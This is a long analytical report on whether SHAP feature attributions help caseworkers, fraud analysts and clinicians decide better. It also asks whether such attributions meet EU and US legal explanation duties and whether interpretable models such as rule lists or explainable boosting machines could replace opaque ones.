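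A trial that recorded caseworkers' beliefs beforehand would avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, Arni registered a field experiment on this subject, also in unemployment insurance (*Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*).

### Alerts and fraud

Many organisations use models to raise alerts that a person must confirm or dismiss. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps with this task, using 159 participants, most of them students. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to classify people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well.

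Their accuracy was 59 percent without SHAP and 61 percent with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a further test indicated that any true difference was smaller than five points. Together, these results are stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference than the lack of significance alone. But the design may have favoured this result, because people who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

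The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each participant half of the cases with SHAP and half without. It also found no significant effect, but with only 57 participants it couldn't have detected a moderate one. The estimate was compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

Studies with professional fraud analysts are closer to the work of a real agency. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three analysts who checked payments to an online retailer. The analysts saw only payments for which the retailer's model's prediction was uncertain. They worked first with the payment data alone, then with the data and the model's score, and finally with the data, the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for explaining tree-based models.

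| Information shown | Payments reviewed | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

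Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Seeing the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above that level. Adding SHAP recovered most of the lost accuracy and took little extra time, but the difference between SHAP and the score alone wasn't statistically significant. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so they had had more practice by the time they saw the explanations.

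In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same retailer and analysts in a more realistic setting. About 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's actual caseload, and analysts could refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. Each experimental condition had 500 payments. Two conditions showed random or irrelevant explanations to test whether an explanation's content mattered.

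They also replaced accuracy with a measure that reflects what the retailer cares about:

$$\text{percent dollar regret}=1-\frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews two legitimate purchases, one of $900 and one of $100, and wrongly blocks one of them. Her accuracy is 50 percent either way. But if the blocked sale is lost, her regret, the share of possible revenue she loses, is 90 percent for blocking the $900 purchase and 10 percent for blocking the $100 one. The full measure also includes the cost of letting fraud through and of driving customers away. With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanation methods added value.

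One reason may be that analysts mostly see borderline cases. The retailer's model scored payments from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved those under 500, which were 82 percent of the total, and rejected those over 617. Most of the payments that analysts reviewed fell between these scores, where the model did little to distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Explaining a score can't help an analyst much if the score is so uninformative. Other organisations that pass only borderline cases to people may have the same problem.

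*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of these studies, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, one of them consisting of real financial transactions. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in unknown inputs, with no explanation. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy.

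However, the results are too uncertain to rule out a useful effect. For the version that fills in unknown inputs by matching, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times the odds without an explanation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.4. If analysts were right 70 percent of the time without an explanation, that interval would include accuracies from about 61 to 77 percent with one.

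All three fraud studies have authors from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and the first two used the same three analysts, so the studies aren't independent of each other. Feedzai has no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't work, which makes the negative results more believable. Results from another organisation would still be useful, as would studies of officials who supervise AI systems, since none of these studies included them.

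### Better results with medical images

Clinicians have taken part in many more studies than officials have, and some of those studies found a benefit. For example, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists, who diagnosed skin lesions first with only an AI system's predictions and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse, and 22 did the same.

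Reviews of the medical literature report different results depending on what they cover. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 23 positive results among 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which isn't limited to imaging, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five of them, made no difference in six, and made it worse in two.

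Counts like these treat small and large studies alike, and they can mix up the effect of adding explanations to a prediction with the effect of providing both. One positive result in the imaging review is an increase from 82.5 to 88.5 percent in neurosurgical diagnosis with "AI-assisted" support that included explanations. If the lower figure is for surgeons without any AI, the prediction alone may account for the whole increase. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of an early test of SHAP, in which five anaesthetists tried to predict which patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. They did better with the model and SHAP than on their own, but nobody tested them with the model alone.

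People may decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone, yet learn nothing from the explanation's content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important made their decisions more accurate, but so did highlighting words at random, perhaps because any highlighting makes people read more carefully. An agency that compares SHAP only with a score with no explanation could therefore credit SHAP with an effect that a random list of features would also have had.

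Images are probably an easier case than risk scores. If an explanation highlights an irregular border on a mole, a dermatologist can look at the border and judge for herself. A counsellor who reads that a degree raised someone's risk can't check this in the same way, because the contribution comes from patterns across thousands of other people, which she can't see.

### Confidence, trust and speed

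Attributions change people's confidence in their decisions more reliably than they change the decisions themselves. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with the matching version of Shapley values as with no explanation, while accuracy hardly changed. With the version that fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, the odds were only 1.11 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the choice of value function, which users normally never hear about, may affect how confident they feel.

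Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine without enough scrutiny. It does, but greater confidence isn't itself over-reliance. To demonstrate over-reliance, a study has to show that people accept more of the model's wrong outputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on an AI whether or not it was right. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier evidence that feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong.

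How confident people become depends on whether they recognise the reasons. In the job-centre experiment, Wan and colleagues identified seven traits that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, including age and whether a contract had ended. They then checked how many of these appeared among SHAP's six inputs. Their regression gives the following average confidence, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Inputs that matched the counsellors' own traits | Score only | Score and SHAP |
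|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which people take an explanation that agrees with them as evidence that they were right. SHAP made a difference of 0.28 points between the two kinds of case, but nearly all of it comes from the first row, where unfamiliar reasons made counsellors less confident. Familiar reasons raised their confidence by only 0.04 points. Judging whether this is a bias also requires knowing whether predictions with familiar reasons are right more often, which the 2022 paper doesn't test.

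The students in the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues described a similar way of using SHAP. They took an intuitive explanation as a sign that the prediction was correct, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence score when the explanation seemed odd. One group noticed that a positive capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, which made no sense to them, so they treated the true chance as higher. This check is reasonable, but it can mislead, because an explanation can seem plausible when the prediction is wrong, and a correct prediction can rest on a pattern that people don't expect.

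Explanations can also reduce trust when they should. The review of AI-assisted medical decisions cites two studies in which clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which could help them catch errors. Lower trust in a survey may therefore be a good sign, and an agency shouldn't choose an explanation method because its staff like it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mentions a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated an AI as more useful when it came with feature explanations, but those ratings don't measure whether patients got better treatment.

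In Jesus and colleagues' study, showing the score cut the average review time by a quarter, and adding SHAP explanations lengthened it by about a second. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that most versions of Shapley values had little effect on the typical review time, though one that replaced unknown inputs with zeros increased it by about 16 percent. An agency hoping to save time would therefore get most of the benefit from showing the score, if its staff can use the score without becoming less accurate.

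### When an attribution is worth showing

Attributions can draw people's attention to particular inputs. In the second experiment by Weerts and colleagues, participants judged whether a model had correctly predicted pupils' results in mathematics. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants mentioned the number of absences without SHAP values, compared with 11 of 29 when SHAP values showed a large contribution from absences. The researchers found similar shifts in 5 of 14 cases. Whether such a shift helps depends on whether the input deserves more attention and what the person can do with it.

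A caseworker can use an attribution if she can check the input it points to. Suppose a welfare model gives a man a high risk score mainly because his file says he missed four appointments. The caseworker may know he was in hospital, or she can call him and find out. SHAP shows her which entry in the file is most worth checking, and she can correct it without understanding the rest of the model. If the score is high mainly because of the man's age, she has nothing to check.

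Expertise also seems to matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes a study by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Explanations based on feature contributions did more than other kinds to help people with some knowledge of the subject understand the model and judge when to trust it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinical staff and people dealing with ambiguous cases. These findings may be compatible, because even a junior clinician knows a lot about medicine.

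Experts may want to know something other than what SHAP usually explains. MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* reports that child-welfare screeners who worked with MIT researchers were less interested in how the model worked than in why its prediction differed from their own intuition. Even a simple model could confuse the screeners if its inputs didn't have plain names.

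SHAP can come closer to answering the experts' question with a better background sample. A counsellor who is surprised by a graduate's high rating wants to know how this graduate differs from other graduates. If the background sample contained only graduates and features were filled in independently, the degree would contribute nothing, and the list would show the counsellor the graduate's age and how she left her job. This might have avoided the conflict over college education, though nobody has tested it. It would also hide that the model treats a degree as a risk factor, so the service would have to tell counsellors that another way.

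Developers are better placed than officials to benefit from attributions because they can look at thousands of cases at once, inspect the training data, and change an input and run the model again. Suppose a fraud model appears extremely accurate, and SHAP shows that most of its predictions depend on a field called "date file closed". A developer who looks into this might find that staff fill in the field only after they have confirmed a fraud. The field therefore reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict, and the model would fail on new cases, where the field is always empty. Similarly, a large contribution from Rotterdam's "spoken language" field could have prompted someone to ask what the code 0 meant.

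The developer can benefit from the attribution without trusting it, because she can use it to decide where to look and then confirm the problem by removing the field and retraining the model. She loses an afternoon if the lead is false, whereas a counsellor who follows a false lead may give someone the wrong rating. But a developer who relies only on attributions will miss errors that don't give any input a suspicious contribution, such as the shortage of young people in Rotterdam's training data.

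## Do attributions give the explanation the law requires?

A list of SHAP values comes close to what US law requires when a lender refuses credit, because the lender only has to name its main reasons. The list alone falls short of EU data protection law, which also gives people a right to know how a system used their data. The rules differ in who gets the explanation and what it must cover.

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it has to cover |
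|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person whom an automated decision affects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
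| US Regulation B | A refused credit applicant | The specific main reasons |
| Model risk guidance for banks | The bank's own validators and its supervisor | Whether the model is sound and fit for its use |

### A refused phone contract

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

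The leading case on what the information must contain began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused her because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information didn't explain her score. The agency provided nothing more, Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

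The second court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but the agency couldn't refuse to explain its system because it was complex. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it had used them.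 The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their side and contest the decision.

A SHAP list is concise and refers to the person's own data. But a list of the six largest contributions omits the rest of the data, and even a complete list doesn't describe the procedure. The two inspection models in the earlier example worked differently but produced the same attributions for a system, so the operator couldn't tell from the list which procedure the inspectorate applied.

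The CJEU also suggested that a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. Such an explanation tells someone to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender in the earlier credit example could tell the refused applicant that either halving her credit use or making no late payments would have got her the loan, but her SHAP values don't show this.

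A counterfactual can also leave out a lot. If the lender mentions only the late payment, the applicant won't learn that her credit use also counted. If the lender tells her she would have needed to be ten years older, she learns something about the model but can't act on it. A letter that listed all the data used, gave the main contributions and the comparison group, and added one or two counterfactuals would come much closer to what the Court described. The lender still couldn't be certain of complying, because the Court left the assessment to national courts and didn't discuss SHAP or any other technique.

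CK's case also shows that an exact explanation can be worthless. SHAP values for the favourable score that the agency disclosed would have added up perfectly, but that score didn't lead to the refusal. The Vienna court worried that the right to information would be useless if companies could give false information. The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. To check SHAP values under this procedure, the authority would need the model, the background sample and the software settings as well as the values themselves.

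### What legal experts found missing

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in data protection law and AI to judge SHAP and two other kinds of explanation against the GDPR. They approached about thirty people, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank had used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to reject two loan applicants as high-risk, one of them wrongly. Every expert saw a global SHAP plot, which ranked the inputs across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision:

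- Local SHAP, shown as two plots, one for each possible outcome.
- DiCE, a table of two counterfactual customers whom the model would have accepted.
- LORE, a pair of rules, one giving the grounds for the rejection and the other describing what would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? | Could she use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
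|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Generally no | Generally no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Generally no |
| LORE | 4 | No or undecided | Divided |

The experts complained that the global plot didn't cover the individual customer. They wanted to know which factors applied to her and how much each one weighed in the result. One also asked about the training data and the percentage at which the bank treated a customer as high-risk. Another suspected that the plot was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a checking account probably wouldn't improve a customer's chances. That expert was trying to infer the effect of a change from a list of contributions, and SHAP doesn't support that inference.

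The experts' opinions of local SHAP ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and some would have preferred plain text to a plot. One thought customers would at least "know where to further inquire" and could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation. The experts wanted much the same information for the wrongly rejected applicant as for the other applicant.

Nine participants are too few to show what lawyers in general think. Some of their criticism concerns the charts rather than the attributions, and a bank could address it by writing its explanation in sentences and adding the missing threshold. The doubts about lawfulness are harder to resolve, because a zero attribution for gender doesn't rule out indirect discrimination through a proxy, and an explanation of one customer's case doesn't include the group results she would need to check for it.

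### The AI Act's new dates

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. SHAP values can help, but deployers also need to know what units the values are in, what background sample they use and what they leave out. The job-centre experiment suggests that showing people a list of inputs doesn't by itself lead them to use a score well.

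Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR right, which applies only to solely automated decisions, it also covers decisions in which a person takes part, as Agent Liability EU's guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out.

The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A SHAP list explains the score, not what an official did with it. Suppose a city investigates the 1,000 welfare recipients with the highest scores. A woman with a score of 0.67 may be investigated partly because her score is high and partly because the city can afford 1,000 investigations rather than 500. SHAP compares her with an average person and doesn't show why the cut-off fell where it did. The city would have to explain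 the cut-off separately, along with any other evidence its officials considered.

Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 13 is in Section 2, so providers don't yet have to comply with it.

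It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It belongs to a different chapter, which suggests that its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the EU did postpone Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk under Article 86. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a stronger claim to an explanation. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but they cover matters such as labelling AI-generated content and don't require anyone to explain a score.

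### Telling people that the picture is incomplete

The UK recently changed its version of the GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on guidance on the new rules. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

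The ICO's *Task 3* guidance lists SHAP among the supplementary tools for explaining opaque models and warns that such tools often only approximate the model. Organisations should recognise that the tools "will not give us a full picture" and make this limitation clear to the staff who use a system and the people it affects. They should also choose tools that follow the model's behaviour closely, and combine them. The ICO recommends showing how the model works, reporting the importance of inputs and their interactions, and adding counterfactuals for individual cases.

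A general warning wouldn't help an applicant much, because she still wouldn't know what was missing. A lender could instead prevent specific misunderstandings by telling her that the listed reasons compare her with the average applicant, that some factors count for more in combination, and that improving one factor might not change the decision.

Even when an explanation tool is available, the ICO advises organisations to use opaque models only after thoroughly considering their risks. For social or demographic data, it tells them to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid "black box" systems.

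### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to explain refusals long before SHAP existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that her score was too low. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it thought she had moved too recently.

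To turn SHAP values into such reasons, a lender can go through these steps:

1. Calculate the contributions to the applicant's score.
2. Group inputs that measure nearly the same thing.
3. Discard the groups that helped her.
4. Rank the others by how much they hurt her.
5. Translate the top few into standard phrases. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

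How a lender groups features can change which reason comes first. If credit use lowers a score by 20 points and three measures of late payment lower it by 10 points each, credit use comes first when the lender ranks all four separately, but late payment comes first when the lender adds its three measures together.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of finding the reasons for a low score. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. For a plain weighted sum, this is the same as choosing between two background samples for SHAP. Suppose that people who just pass the earlier lender's threshold use 66 percent of their credit and have 0.1 late payments on average, so their average score is 560. The refused applicant's contributions are then:

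| Compared with | Credit use | Late payments | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −40 | −16 | Credit use |
| Applicants who just passed | −8 | −72 | Late payments |

Both rankings comply, so US law allows more than one correct list of reasons, which suits SHAP well. SHAP fits the law less closely for boosted trees, because the two methods in the commentary assume that each factor has its own points, while a tree model awards points for combinations of factors. SHAP divides those points among the inputs, and a lender has to argue that the result is close enough to the commentary's methods.

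In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender can't use an algorithm so complex that it prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when that isn't the real reason. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars, because they interpret Regulation B and don't create the duty.

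### What bank supervisors need to know

Bank supervisors care less about the reasons for a decision about a single customer than about model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or misjudges its position because a model is wrong or misused. Under influential US guidance from 2011, a bank should show that the model's design is sound, compare its predictions with outcomes, and let people who didn't build it challenge it. Attributions can't replace the comparison with outcomes, but they can help with the challenge by giving validators something to investigate. They help less if they skip the opaque stage of the calculation, as in the SHARC proposal.

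A 2025 paper on explainability from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, acknowledges that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could still accept some models that are hard to explain, if the models perform better and banks have adequate safeguards. Supervisors could restrict models that determine a bank's capital requirement to certain kinds of risk, or set a floor below which the models can't push the requirement. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands why it is bad. A borrower who is refused a loan has no equivalent protection, so she depends more on the explanation.

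### A workable minimum or a legal risk?

The case for attributions as a workable minimum is practical. A lender that uses boosted trees can't satisfy the CJEU by sending applicants thousands of leaf values. SHAP gives the lender a short statement about the individual case, at little cost, and the ICO accepts such tools with conditions. Without them, applicants might get something as vague as the "equal weighting" that CK was offered.

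Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls post-hoc explanations used for compliance "legally fragile" because they leave systems open to manipulation and can conceal bias. Tran's paper is about international politics and cites no statute or judgment for this claim, but a lawyer could make the argument. Suppose an applicant who was refused credit sues, and her expert recalculates the SHAP values with another reasonable background sample. Late payments now rank as the top factor instead of credit use. The expert also shows that the lender would have refused the applicant even with average credit use.

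Under Regulation B, neither finding should be much of a problem for the lender, because it may choose between methods and its reasons don't have to be enough on their own to explain the refusal. Both findings are more damaging under the GDPR, because the lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied, and the expert has shown that its list depended partly on a choice made after the decision. The lender chose the model, and it can't answer that a model this complicated allowed no better explanation, since the CJEU held that complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain.

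So the minimum is workable under US credit law but risky as a complete answer under the GDPR. A lender could reduce the risk by recording the background sample, software version and settings for every explanation, and by rerunning the model to test the reasons before sending them. These records matter because attributions can vary between runs, and a lender that can't reproduce its explanation will struggle to defend it.

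### Counting unexplained decisions

Regulators might also want to know how often a deployed system makes decisions that nobody can explain adequately. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring this with an "Explainability Debt Score". For each decision in a weekly sample of 500, the organisation calculates the quality of the explanation:

$$Q=0.5\,EC+0.3\,CMC+0.2\,TS$$

$EC$ is the share of the variation in the prediction that the eight most important SHAP features account for. $CMC$ measures how well SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of the inputs. $TS$ measures how similar the explanations of comparable decisions are from week to week. The debt score is the proportion of decisions for which no available method reaches the required quality, which Pathak sets at 0.75. Other parts of the framework forecast the score, test the most sensitive decisions separately, and trigger human review.

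Pathak's evidence comes from one unnamed fraud-detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. Its accuracy stayed stable, but its debt score rose from 0.11 in the first week to 0.23 in week 52, when auditors asked why the system had denied a particular transaction. Pathak reports that six months earlier, a trend line had projected that the score would pass its limit of 0.25 in week 50.

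The published numbers don't support this. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week, less than a third of the 0.008 that Pathak reports. At 0.008 a week, the score of 0.17 in week 26 would have reached the limit by week 36. On the day of the audit, the score was still below the limit it had supposedly passed.

Another main finding has similar problems. Transactions above $10,000 supposedly made up 12 percent of the volume, had a debt score of 0.62, and accounted for 78 percent of the total debt. But 12 percent of 0.62 is about 0.07, which is roughly a third of the total of 0.23, not 78 percent. The weekly sample deliberately overrepresented large transactions, which made up about 47 percent of it, but using that share gives 0.29, which is more than the total.

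Pathak also writes that Article 13 has required providers to explain individual decisions on demand since August 2026. The Omnibus postponed that article, which in any case concerns information for deployers. The AI Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the Act may not treat the system in the case study as high-risk.

Even if the numbers were correct, the score would not measure what the law requires. Suppose a decision depends equally on 20 inputs. The top eight cover 40 percent, so $Q$ can't exceed 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the decision counts as unexplained even if the attributions are exact, stable and confirmed by LIME. A decision that depends on two inputs can score a perfect 1 even if the customer never learns what would have changed the decision. The framework includes a monthly check of whether experts accept the explanations, but Pathak reports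 no results from it.

Regular sampling, with separate figures for the most serious decisions, is still a good idea. A regulator could use it to measure something closer to the legal duty, such as the share of refusal letters whose stated reasons are confirmed by rerunning the model, or the share that name a change that would have reversed the decision.

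## Can an interpretable model match the opaque one?

On tabular data, an interpretable model often predicts about as well as an opaque one. An agency that uses an interpretable model has less need for SHAP, because people can read the model itself. Some interpretable models are less accurate, though, and even a small difference matters to an agency that makes many decisions. A readable model can also be unfair or wrong, as Amsterdam found when it tried one on welfare applications.

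### Rudin's case against opaque models

The best-known case for giving up opaque models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She argues that complicated models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful inputs, once analysts have prepared the data properly. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms it tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team made significant improvements by interpreting its models, finding mistakes in the data and rebuilding the inputs.

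She also argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, the reader doesn't know which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong.

This argument works best against explanations that imitate the model, such as a small decision tree trained to copy its predictions. SHAP doesn't produce a copy, so it has no such error rate. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much detail fits SHAP better, since SHAP can produce the same attributions for a case from two different models.

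Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, produced a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

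One advantage of the three rules is that a judge can easily see what to object to. The rules count being a 19-year-old man against a defendant, and they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores the current charge too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A short model also reduces the chance of clerical error because it needs fewer entries. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

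Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model. She has worked on many high-stakes applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, but this is still one researcher's experience.

### Trade secrets, images and small losses

Replacing a complicated model with a simple one doesn't help if the owner keeps the simple one secret. Rudin says that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. But a company can't easily charge for predictions that customers could work out from three rules, so it has a reason to keep its model secret or complicated.

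Rudin sees policy as the only way around this and suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. She accepts that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work. It would also lead to disputes about what counts as equal performance. The weaker rule avoids most of these problems and would at least force organisations to try an interpretable model.

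Images and text are harder for her argument. In 2018 she pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. These networks add up the similarities to reach an answer, so the comparisons they display are the ones they used. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. However, they still compute similarity with a deep network that nobody can interpret.

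Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to "noisy" problems, where people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. She acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which she considers mostly noise-free. The AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings don't fit neatly into either category, because the input is text but even experts disagree about the right rating.

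Other critics think accuracy losses are common. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* says there is often a trade-off between performance and explainability, particularly with neural networks. Rotterdam investigated about 1,000 people in an average year, so a readable model that was right about one percentage point fewer of them would have led to ten more unnecessary investigations. For a tax authority with a million audits, the same loss would mean 10,000 more unnecessary audits. Readability might make up for this if it helps staff find larger errors, as it did in New York, but an agency can't assume that it will.

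### A sum of curves

The three-rule model is very restrictive. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, is more flexible. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosted trees, usually with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)\Big)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$, and $f_{jk}$ is a surface that gives points for each combination of inputs $j$ and $k$. As in Rotterdam's model, $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the model predicts a quantity instead of a probability, $\sigma$ is unnecessary.

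Training uses boosting, as for Rotterdam's model, but each tree may ask questions about only one input:

1. Fit a small tree that uses only the first input, then one that uses only the second, and so on through all of them.
2. Repeat the whole cycle, often thousands of times. Each step is tiny, so it matters little which input goes first.
3. Add up all the trees for each input. Together they make one curve, which the software stores as a table.
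4. Look for pairs of inputs that help to explain the remaining errors, and fit surfaces for the most useful ones.

Each of the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model could mix several inputs, so nobody could merge them into something shorter. In an EBM, each tree about age depends on age alone, so thousands of them add up to a single age curve.

The following invented model ranks AI systems for inspection. It has no pair terms and no $\sigma$, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Every system starts with 10 points.

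| Input | Value | Share of systems | Points | Points minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents last year | None | 60% | 0 | −5.6 |
| | One | 30% | 12 | +6.4 |
| | Two or more | 10% | 20 | +14.4 |
| Time since last audit | Under 12 months | 50% | 0 | −6.1 |
| | 12 to 24 months | 30% | 15 | +8.9 |
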